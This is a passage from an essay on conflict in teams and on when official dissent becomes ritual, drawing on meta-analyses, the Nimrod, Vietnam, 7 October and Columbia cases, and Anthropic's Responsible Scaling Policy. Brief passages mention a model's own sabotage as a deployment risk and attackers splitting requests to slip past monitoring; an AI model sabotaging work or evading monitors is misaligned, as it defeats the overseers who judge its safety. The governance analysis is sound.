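Task conflict and relationship conflict often occur together. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, found an average correlation of 0.54 between them, where 0 means that two things are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion. Simons and Peterson (2000), in *Task conflict and relationship conflict in top management teams*, considered three possible explanations. In the running example, when an executive objects that the safety team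 tested the filters only against amateurs, the head of safety may hear an accusation of carelessness. The executive may also make a fair point so harshly that anyone would resent it. Or the friction may have come first, and colleagues may mistake an old grudge for a technical dispute.

A chair can stop harsh language and can choose another critic if there is a grudge, but misunderstanding is harder to prevent. In the experiment by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, groups that used devil's advocacy had more personal friction than groups in free discussion, so assigning the role gives the critic little protection, even though everyone knows that the critic is doing a job. Nemeth's experiments suggest that assigning the role also weakens the objection.

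Expecting conflict may impair people's thinking before a debate begins. De Dreu and Weingart describe an experiment by Carnevale and Probst (1998) in which people who expected a cooperative negotiation thought more flexibly and creatively than a control group, while those who expected a hostile one became much less flexible and creative. Carnevale and Probst attributed this to tension using up attention that people need for the problem. A chair who introduces dialectical inquiry as a contest between two teams could therefore reduce the careful thinking it is meant to produce.

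Management teams are often advised to argue about substance and avoid personal matters. *Too Hot to Handle* explains that some researchers justify this advice by arguing that facts and logic can resolve task conflicts. Facts and logic are less likely to resolve conflicts over ill-structured problems. Two competent reviewers can read the same clean test result differently, and if no further test can settle the matter in time, each may start to wonder about the other's motives.

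### What happens in teams at work

Amason (1996), in *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making*, examined two samples of top management teams and reported that conflict had contradictory effects on their decisions. Later writers often cited the study in support of the idea that task conflict can help a team. The correlations that De Dreu and Weingart list for it support a weaker claim. Relationship conflict had a correlation of −0.43 with performance, and task conflict had one of −0.11, so teams that disagreed more about the task did slightly worse. But the two kinds of conflict also had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. A standard formula estimates the relation between task conflict and performance among teams with equal amounts of friction:

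(−0.11 + 0.43 × 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38²) ≈ +0.06

Task conflict looks mildly harmful when considered alone because friction tends to come with it. After controlling for friction, the apparent harm almost disappears.

Management textbooks went further and taught that task conflict was largely good for teams. Three meta-analyses have since tested this. De Dreu and Weingart concluded that task conflict was as bad for performance as relationship conflict. De Wit (2013), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, presents a larger analysis, first published with Greer and Jehn in 2012, which found no overall relation between task conflict and performance. When the researchers reran it on the older studies alone, they got much the same pattern as De Dreu and Weingart, so the change came from newer studies. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, then more than doubled the number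 of samples and found a small negative relation after all:

| Meta-analysis | Size | Task conflict and performance | Relationship conflict and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 studies | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| De Wit | 116 studies | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 samples | −0.09 | −0.28 |

Based on the latest figures, a team with more friction than average has about a 41% chance of performing better than average, and a team with more task conflict than average has about a 47% chance. These estimates assume that conflict and performance both follow bell curves. Friction is the larger problem, and disagreement about the task makes little difference on average.

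The correlation between task conflict and performance varies widely around that average. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it lies between −0.48 and +0.30 in 80% of settings. De Wit had found a slightly positive correlation in top management teams (0.09) and a negative one in lower-level teams (−0.21). With more data, Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, so seniority may not protect executive teams from the harm that task conflict can do.

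The result also depends on how performance is measured. Task conflict correlated at −0.21 with team effectiveness, meaning how well a team meets its goals, and at +0.19 with decision quality. The second figure is more relevant to a launch meeting, but it comes from only eight samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.67, which is compatible with a moderate harm or a large benefit.

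For the other costs, de Wit's analysis is more informative:

| Outcome for the team | Correlation with task conflict | Correlation with relationship conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.45 | −0.53 |
| Commitment | −0.31 | −0.47 |
| Satisfaction | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| Cohesion | 0.00 | −0.44 |

Even task conflict is associated with much lower trust. The reported figures probably overstate this link, as de Wit acknowledges, because the same people often answered the questions about conflict and trust, and a bad mood may make someone's answers to both more negative.

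### Does the conflict cause the poor performance?

All the studies in De Dreu and Weingart's analysis measured conflict that was already there. A failing team has more to argue about and more reason to assign blame, so poor performance may produce conflict as well as result from it. Yuan and colleagues found some support for this. The estimated correlation between task conflict and performance was only −0.03 in studies that measured conflict first and performance later, compared with −0.17 in studies that measured both at once. This difference disappeared when they accounted for other features of the studies, but the correlation was still more negative when team members rated their own performance.

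The results also depend on the wording of the questionnaire. Studies using the most common scale, which has items about "conflicts" and "disagreements", found a correlation of about −0.12 between task conflict and performance. Studies using a newer scale, which has items about debates and discussions of ideas, found about +0.17. Part of this gap may reflect other differences between the studies. Still, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry are closer to organised debate than to the quarrelling that the older scale picks up, so the surveys may overstate how much the procedures harm performance.

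A written procedure could even prevent some process conflict, which is disagreement about who should do what, because executives would know in advance who will criticise the plan, who will answer and who will decide. Yuan and colleagues found that process conflict had a correlation of −0.33 with performance, which was more negative than the correlation for relationship conflict.

### When the disagreement is about the company's direction

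The most discouraging evidence concerns executives who disagree about strategy. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles and concluded that such disagreement harms both decision-making and company performance. Nearly all the articles included a prediction about its effects, and according to Rice Business' *When Conflict Leads to Worse Outcomes*, every prediction was that it would help. Rice Business, where one of the researchers works, reports that disagreement causes relations between the managers to break down, and that they then share less of the information that only their own departments have.

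Senior managers who disagree apparently mention fewer facts than those who agree, which seems to contradict the advice to look for a sincere dissenter. Among the student groups choosing which pilot to hire, those that disagreed mentioned more facts than those that agreed. One likely reason for the difference is that the students had no departments to protect. They also shared the goal of finding the best pilot. Samba and colleagues define strategic dissent as disagreement about what the company's goals and strategy should be, and a better argument about a single decision may never satisfy people who disagree about that.

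An executive who wants to delay the flaw-finding model may doubt the filters, or may think the company should release powerful models more slowly in general, and an AI developer can easily confuse the two. If the disagreement is about the general pace, every launch will reopen it, and the executives will get better at arguing without learning much about the model. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on an acceptable level of risk at a separate meeting, then using the launch debate to decide whether this model meets that standard. People who lose the argument about the standard may still resent it, but they will not have to present their objection as a complaint about the filters.

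### What makes disagreement cheaper

The best-supported way to limit the harm to a team is to keep task conflict from becoming personal. In De Dreu and Weingart's analysis, task conflict correlated at −0.35 with performance in studies where it was closely tied to relationship conflict, but only −0.10 where the tie was weak. Both later meta-analyses found the same pattern. However, the pattern describes differences between studies, and de Wit warns that it may not hold for individual teams.

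Trust probably helps to keep task conflict separate from relationship conflict. Simons and Peterson found that the two were less closely related in teams whose members trusted one another. But teams with more task conflict also tend to have less trust, so arguing may reduce the trust that makes it safe to argue. It would be sensible to introduce structured debate when relations are good, rather than in the middle of a crisis.

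Practice may help too, as it did for the managers in the 1989 experiment whichever approach they used. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict did less harm in settings where it was more common, which could be because people learned to handle it. But this result disappeared in their fuller analysis, and de Wit had found a weak trend in the opposite direction. Teams that had been together longer did no better than new ones, so spending time together is evidently not the same as practising how to disagree.

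The argument for rotating the critic's role is plausible but mostly untested. If the same executive attacks every plan, colleagues are likely to associate the attacks with that person, whereas rotation spreads the resentment. Everyone also learns how it feels to have a plan attacked. Chanin and Simko's idea goes further by having each subgroup argue for the other's plan. But rotation sometimes gives the job to someone who knows little about the model, so a company could rotate the role only among people who understand the evidence. It could also keep the group small, since *The effects of top management team size and interaction norms*, by Amason and Sapienza, found more cognitive and affective conflict in larger top management teams.

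A clear end to the debate should protect commitment. Samba and colleagues point out that agreement matters most once a company has to carry out its strategy, because it helps people coordinate. Yuan and colleagues found that friction's correlation with performance became more negative over time, which is indirect evidence that friction gets worse if a team leaves it alone. So the chair should announce when the decision is final and what everyone now has to do.

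For a dangerous model, though, complete commitment would be a mistake. Staff who still have doubts about a launch may be the first to notice that it is going wrong. Before closing the debate, the executives can write down what would reopen it, such as a confirmed case of someone getting past the filters. A critic can then support the decision without promising to ignore new evidence.

### Is a close-knit company in more danger?

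Many employees of an AI developer believe in its mission and own shares in it. De Wit's analysis gives little reason to think that a team must give up cohesion to disagree. Cohesion was unrelated to task conflict on average, although the results varied widely between studies. Janis would have worried about a group with so much in common, but his theory has weak support. A shared mission may even make criticism easier to accept, because the head of safety has less reason to suspect a colleague who wants the same thing. *Why won't task conflict cooperate?*, a review of the research, lists shared values and aligned goals among the group characteristics that affect how task conflict relates to performance.

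The danger comes from the beliefs that people who like one another also share. If everyone joined because they thought the company should build powerful models before its rivals, nobody is likely to list that belief as an assumption, so neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry will test it.

Disagreement is also harder when colleagues own shares in the company, because a delay can reduce their savings. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of stock, and colleagues expect a month's delay to lower its value by 1%. A critic who asks for that month is asking the engineer to give up $20,000, and everyone else in the room to give up money in proportion to what they own, which makes the objection much easier to take personally. Shareholders have a reason to listen, since they would also lose money in a disaster, but they can lose no more than their shares are worth, and people outside the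 company could lose far more. Trust and practice do not change these incentives, and an assigned critic who owns shares has them too. A critic without shares would be freer to ask for the delay, but would probably have to come from outside and would need the engineers' help to understand the model.

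## When does official dissent become a ritual?

Official dissent becomes a ritual when an organisation still requires criticism but nothing the critic finds could change the decision. This can happen to an outside critic who owns no shares as easily as to an insider. It happens in four main ways: colleagues learn to ignore a critic who always objects, leaders treat the review as proof that they were careful, the critic softens objections to keep access, or the review comes after the real decision.

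### How criticism loses its effect

A critic who opposes everything gives colleagues little reason to listen. Suppose five of every 100 launch plans have a serious flaw. If a critic opposes all 100, each objection has a 5% chance of being right. If another critic opposes only 20, including four of the five flawed plans, each objection has a 20% chance of being right. The second critic's objections deserve four times as much attention, but that critic misses one flawed plan. A company can reduce this problem by asking for a critique of every plan and allowing the critic to conclude that the launch should go ahead.

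After American intelligence agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted a formal way to challenge their assessments. *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how intelligence managers worried that official dissent would become a ritual. Some thought the role would push a devil's advocate towards ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone would know it was role-play. One senior official, George Carver, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are.

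The next two problems come from the way leaders and critics treat each other. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, watched both develop during the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he called the process "the domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, and the escalation continued. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good for having fought for what was right, and that the others felt good for having given his side a full hearing.

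Ball's dissent was sincere, but his colleagues turned it into a role, which Nemeth's experiments suggest weakens dissent. The White House also used its doubters to reassure the public. One of Thomson's colleagues, who also had doubts about the war, spent three quarters of his working time on public relations, including drafting the president's replies to important critics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and tried unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title. An AI developer could similarly reassure the public by announcing that its toughest internal critics had reviewed a launch, without revealing what they recommended.

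Thomson called the critic's side of the problem the "effectiveness" trap. Officials kept quiet on one issue so that powerful people would listen to them on the next. This can be sensible once, but the same reasoning applies every time. A head of safety who expects the next model to be more dangerous has a good reason to save influence for it, and will have the same reason to wait again when that model arrives. Critics who don't soften their views may lose their roles. Thomson wrote that as Vietnam became a more sensitive issue, senior generalists took over from the experts, and loyal "can-do guys" replaced people who had become pessimistic.

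Thomson was one witness, and he opposed the policy he described. He also admitted that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. His account is good evidence of how tolerated dissent can make everyone comfortable, but not of how much difference Ball made.

The fourth problem is timing. By the day of a launch review, a company may have promised customers a date, reserved computers and briefed the press. The critic's objection is as good as it would have been a month earlier, but it is now much harder to accept. Some reviews come even later, as when Britain commissioned a safety review of the Nimrod aircraft after using it for decades.

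### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had flown for some 30 years when BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up its safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The physical cause, according to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), was leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

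*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry he led, calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people writing the safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because of its long record, so they treated the work as paperwork and missed the main dangers. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. Hindsight makes any hazard look easier to find, but safety engineers ordinarily look for fuel near hot pipes.

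Nobody in this process objected effectively. QinetiQ was there to give independent advice, but it could not ground the aircraft, and its presence did not stop the others from accepting a bad document. The document may even have been worse than none, because an engineer who might have inspected the pipe could reasonably think that somebody already had. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

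After the review, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which began work in April 2010. The MAA External Audit Panel recorded that the authority described itself as an independent, autonomous regulator of air safety in defence. Britain therefore replaced advice with regulatory authority, but a regulator that assumes an aircraft is "safe anyway" could make the same mistake.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

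Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in 1973. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* reports that by 2023 only a handful of staff remained, and Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that the army had also lowered the rank of the unit's commander.

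The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit objected before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* gives the dates, citing a television report about a letter the officer wrote that December. The officer sent written warnings to decision-makers throughout the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. The officer also presented the argument at a strategy session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

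The army believed that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, but the officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. On the reported evidence, the officer was right about Hamas's intentions. The warning did not describe a mass invasion or give a date, however, so a commander who believed it might have prepared for rockets instead.

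The officer wrote the letter after the attack and had an obvious interest in appearing to have been right. But so many people received the notes that inventing them would have been very risky, and The Cipher Brief also mentions two written assessments from that September. The warnings are therefore fairly well established. Their effect is less clear, though they did not lead the army to prepare for the attack. The unit could write to anyone and speak to the intelligence chief, but it had no power to order an alert.

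People outside the unit had more specific evidence. Israel had possessed a Hamas invasion plan for years, and soldiers watching the border had reported suspicious activity. Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, reports that the army dismissed an officer who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary". The soldiers were reporting what they saw, and no role required them to disagree. Their warnings failed too, so the unit's official status cannot fully explain why its own warnings failed. The unit would have had a much stronger case if it had combined its argument about Hamas's motives with the invasion plan and the border reports.

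The official record is still incomplete. The army's early inquiries left out its handling of the plan, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel*, and a later review found that five of them needed redoing, according to Bob's *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations*. The army then appointed a retired general, Roni Numa, to examine how it had handled the plan, and he was still investigating in July 2026. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes him as saying that Hamas's plans had been "placed at our doorstep" for nearly a decade.

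A stronger devil's advocate unit might also have failed. In *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), Stein argues that political leaders' priorities determine which warnings they heed. In the summer of 2023, the leaders of two Israeli intelligence agencies warned that the country's enemies saw its internal divisions as weakness and might go to war. Although they had far more standing than a devil's advocate, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu discounted their warning because it conflicted with his political agenda. Stein concludes that no organisational reform can fix this problem. That seems too strong, since Stein also thinks the alarm might have sounded if intelligence officers had been more open to the border observers. Better procedures might have helped at lower levels even if they could not change the prime minister's mind.

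### Dissent at NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers who feared such damage asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board criticised NASA for making the engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe. The engineers could not prove their case without the pictures, which they had no authority to order.

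NASA later wrote a formal dissent process into its rules. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or register a dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the agreed facts and each side's position and recommendation, then send it to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. The joint document makes it harder for a manager to pass on a weak version of the objection.

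A prominent test of NASA's new openness came in 2006. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" before a shuttle launch because they worried that foam could again fall off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely.

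One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right about the risk. The dissent was not a ritual, though, because the objectors had high rank and their own technical staff, Griffin had to answer them in public, and they agreed not to appeal only because a specific safeguard was in place. In 2024, NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its crew after disagreements about the reliability of its thrusters. Bill Nelson, then the head of NASA, said the agency had lost two shuttles because its culture had not let information come forward. Nelson was assessing his own agency, however, and two famous decisions cannot show how NASA treats dissent from ordinary engineers.

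### Are the famous failures typical?

Defenders of official dissent can fairly reply that people hear about its failures but not its successes. Suppose a review catches the flaws in six out of ten dangerous plans. The other four lead to accidents, and public inquiries study only those four. Readers of the inquiries will see only failures, even though the review prevented most of the accidents.

For example, in a 1976 American experiment, outside "B Teams" competed with government analysts on three questions about the Soviet Union. According to Marchio, the teams studying missile accuracy and air defences worked constructively and without publicity. The third team wrote a polemic about Soviet objectives, which promptly leaked. Intelligence officers now remember the whole experiment as a classic case of politicised analysis, mainly because of that team.

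Marchio found other favourable verdicts. A 1977 study by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence called devil's advocacy "very useful" in one national estimate, and a panel that reviewed the technique in 1982 thought it could have substantial value despite a mixed record. Both verdicts were opinions from inside the agencies, and neither the study nor the panel compared assessments made with and without a devil's advocate.

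A systematic evaluation would include the cases that drew little attention. But *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that the agencies had made little effort to measure whether their techniques worked. Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for testing an analysis, such as devil's advocacy, listing key assumptions or comparing rival explanations. Agencies had trained their staff in these techniques for years, particularly after their mistaken reports about Iraqi weapons.

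The researchers then examined three small samples of intelligence reports:

| Sample | Reports | Showed use of a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Reports generally covered a wider range of outcomes when analysts used a technique. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the analysts chose when to use one and may have chosen subjects that suited it. Artner and colleagues also did not check whether the reports turned out to be right. Most of the 18 reports used scenarios, and none is described as using devil's advocacy. One used two competing teams, which is closer to dialectical inquiry, but the researchers could not tell whether the teams really disagreed.

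Earlier tests had mixed results. In a study published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and did little in another. In a 2004 study, a technique for comparing competing hypotheses reduced people's bias towards evidence they agreed with, but only among participants without a professional intelligence background. Artner and colleagues warn that such techniques are unlikely to help if they become box-checking exercises. They propose controlled experiments under realistic conditions, which would show whether the techniques work more reliably than famous failures or users' satisfaction can.

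Official dissent may have quiet successes, which is a good reason not to conclude that it usually fails, but this possibility is not evidence that it usually works. An organisation that wants credit for its quiet successes should keep a record of them.

### What might keep dissent effective

Managers may prefer the remedies that have the least effect. In a 1974 study, Colby's staff considered options ranging from an occasional challenger to a new office large enough to follow every major estimate. They concluded that managers generally found the options least likely to have a real effect the most acceptable. A compromise proposal in February 1975 would have appointed a senior devil's advocate for especially important or controversial estimates and required a written report in the most serious cases. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

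Rotating the critic's job helps with two of the four problems. Colleagues have less time to learn to ignore a particular critic, and someone who will soon return to another job has less to gain from protecting their place in the discussions. But a new critic has less credibility, and trust takes time to build. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 book on the Israeli unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who judged that the unit worked best when the intelligence chief trusted its head. Their conclusion comes from history and the experience of former officials, and there is little direct evidence on how long a critic should serve.

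Independent staff and data matter because a critic who depends on the proposers for information can only question what they provide. The Israeli unit was much smaller than the organisation it criticised, and according to the book, the growing volume of data was widening the gap. The book also reports that confrontation could exclude the critics from working discussions, which left them less well informed. NASA set up a separate engineering and safety centre in 2003 that can run its own tests, so its critics do not have to rely on other people's results. The Nimrod case shows that legal independence is not enough, because an independent adviser still has to look for the hazard.

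Requiring decision-makers to answer objections in writing makes it harder for them to thank the critic and carry on. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from experiments where devil's advocacy did better when proposers had to respond to the critics. Written answers can also become a ritual if managers reply to every objection that they have "noted the concern". In a useful answer, the decision-maker would state which part of the objection they reject, on what evidence, and what finding would reopen the question. For the flaw-finding model, the executives might write that they accept the risk of split-up requests because monitoring should detect them within a day, and that they will restrict access if a trial attack goes undetected for longer.

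The power to delay lets a critic affect a decision even when the leader would rather not hear the objection. Suppose a two-week delay costs $20 million and a serious flaw would cost $1 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of leading the company to find and prevent such a flaw. A critic might use the power too often because they don't pay for the delay, so a company could allow two such delays a year and let the board end either early by giving written reasons. The limit would also encourage the critic to save the power for the worst plans. NASA's case suggests that a leader can keep the final say without making dissent pointless, but no experiment has compared critics who have this power with critics who don't.

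In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a more ambitious remedy, multiple advocacy. A leader hears several officials argue for the options they actually favour, instead of appointing a critic. George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly comparable expertise, information, staff and influence, the leader took part, and there was enough time for debate. A neutral manager, who should not argue for any option, would look after the process, strengthen weak advocates and bring in missing views.

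Ball's position did not meet the test of balance, because the secretaries of state and defence both outranked him and supported the war. In an AI company, the people who want to launch a model may similarly have more staff and better access to the chief executive than those who want to restrict it. George's evidence came from the history of American foreign policy, so it cannot separate the effect of the procedure from that of a leader who wanted to hear disagreement. The experiment in which students hired a pilot gives his idea some separate support, since groups did much better when a member really preferred the best candidate. Multiple advocacy is still vulnerable to the problem Stein describes, because adding advocates does not stop a leader who has already chosen from listening politely without reconsidering.

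### Signs that an outsider could count

An auditor or regulator does not have to guess whether executives are sincere. Most of these problems leave traces in dates and documents:

| What to count | Possible sign of a ritual | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of objections that changed a plan | Close to zero over many decisions | Proposers repaired the flaws before the review |
| Share of reviews that opposed the plan | Almost none, or almost all | The plans were unusually good or bad |
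| Time between the critique and the first public commitment | The critique came afterwards | Critics had raised the same points earlier |
| Share of objections with a specific written answer | Few, or many with the same wording | Managers answered in meetings |
| Share of the critics' requests for data or tests that managers granted | Few | The requests were expensive or irrelevant |
| Number and rank of the critics | Falling as the workload grows | Better tools have replaced some staff |

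The number of objections that changed a plan is the most useful figure and the easiest to misread. If one objection in 20 deserves to change a plan, a fair process will still produce no changes in 20 objections about 36% of the time. After 60 objections, the chance of no change falls to about 5%. An auditor therefore needs several years of records, or records from several companies, before a count of zero is much evidence that dissent has become a ritual.

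Companies could also improve the figure without improving their decisions. A team that knows an auditor is counting can leave a few small mistakes for the critic to find. The auditor should therefore count only changes to who receives a model, when they receive it or which safeguards apply, and should include objections to earlier drafts so that problems fixed quietly also count. It would also help to trace ten randomly chosen serious objections from the critic's first note to the final decision, because dissent has become a ritual if nobody can say who read them.

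## How do AI developers make these decisions now?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, specialists assess the risks and senior people decide what to do about them. Anthropic also asks other staff to look for weaknesses in the assessment, which is a mild form of devil's advocacy. None of the three has published a rule requiring anyone to write a counterplan.

| Developer | Who makes the case | Who has to look for faults | Who decides | Closest approach |
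|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff specialists | Other staff, and usually some outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Expert approach with some devil's advocacy |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | No separate critic | Company leadership | Expert approach |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write a safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body | Expert approach with a review |

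These are the written rules. Executives may argue much more than the rules require, or less.

### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present form, version 3.4, on 8 July 2026. It was still the newest version on the web page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December. The main document it requires is a Risk Report, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks their benefits justify them. Each report goes through four steps:

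1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks other staff for comments, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any plans that depend on it.
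4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

The second step is the closest any of the three developers comes to devil's advocacy. Its strength is that the comments accompany the report, so an objection should reach the chief executive, and later the board, even if the specialists who wrote the draft think it is wrong.

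But the policy leaves out the step in which proposers revise their work until the critics accept it. The specialists "may" use the comments to improve the report. Nobody has to answer a particular objection or show the new draft to the people who raised it.

The reviewers also criticise the assessment rather than the plan. For the flaw-finding model, a reviewer could easily point out that the safety team had tested the filters only against amateurs. The reviewer would have less reason to mention that software maintainers could be given the model first, because the review asked whether the analysis was sound. Yet the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use that analysis to decide the company's plans for development and deployment.

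Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to share what it finds. This promise is valuable, but it does not require a risk case, which is a structured argument that the system is not safe enough for its intended use.

### Reports and releases run on different schedules

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of what it is releasing. Each report covers models released up to a cutoff date, which can be 30 days before publication. A model released the day after the cutoff could therefore go about seven months before appearing in a report.

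Two exceptions shorten the wait. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself. However, the four steps apply to Risk Reports, and the policy does not prescribe an internal critique for these shorter analyses. Staff could also have been using the internal model for weeks by the time the analysis appears.

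The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant development and deployment decisions as they arise. If Anthropic puts a risky model into internal use between reports, it has to describe in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is a good way to learn from mistakes, but the criticism comes after the decision. The policy has no separate review for starting a training run.

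Anthropic does more than version 3.4 requires. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the company's review process before internal deployment and on Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may raise useful objections, but its approval is weak evidence of safety.

The company added two more measures at the end of November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and the wait may get longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). On the same day, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Neither measure is in version 3.4, and both came from the chief executive rather than from a reviewer's objection under the policy.

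The 14-day wait could be very useful to a critic, because it leaves enough time for two engineers to spend three days writing a critique and for the company to run an extra test. But the wait is meant to slow down AI's improvement of itself, and no published rule assigns anyone to argue against the plan during it.

### When the board and the trust have to approve

Normally the board and the trust learn of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The board and the trust have to approve the Risk Report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a company's models add little danger because other developers' models are already dangerous. For the flaw-finding model, the safety team might argue that attackers can already rent a rival's model that is nearly as good.

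It makes sense to demand more scrutiny of this argument because, although it can be correct, every developer can use it about every other, and it always favours going ahead. When Anthropic relies on it, the report has to compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation.

The phrase "major role" is the weak point. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about what the phrase means, so one of the two people whose decision might need approval has a large say in whether it does. The board and the trust see the report in any case and can object, but the company may already have started to carry out the decision by then, and objecting at that stage is harder than withholding approval.

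### When outsiders have to review the report

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot tell whether they agree with its conclusions. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that the public version leaves out that much. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.2 in April, and since then the trust has also been able to request an outside review at any time. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

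The first condition is harder to judge. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the normal rate. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying effective computing power by 9, a doubled year's is equivalent to multiplying it by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

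Nobody can measure that pace exactly, and the result can be very close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold in July.

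On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company bases this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. It is unclear whether this makes outside review compulsory. The rule on reviews refers to a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic did not think its newest released model had done so. But the policy also lists outside review of Risk Reports among the things the company will do once it meets the threshold. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It could remove the doubt by treating every later report as one that needs outside review.

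Even a compulsory review comes late, because Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, then asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments can therefore arrive 37 days after the board receives the report, which the chief executive has already approved. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may require this later. Until then, a full outside review will mostly influence the public and the company's next decision.

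Unlike employees, neither the reviewers nor their organisation is allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, so they would lose no money from a delay. They can publish their disagreements, and the policy asks them to recommend further ways to reduce the risk. Those recommendations are the closest thing to a counterplan in the policy, but the reviewers do not have to combine them into an alternative that executives could choose.

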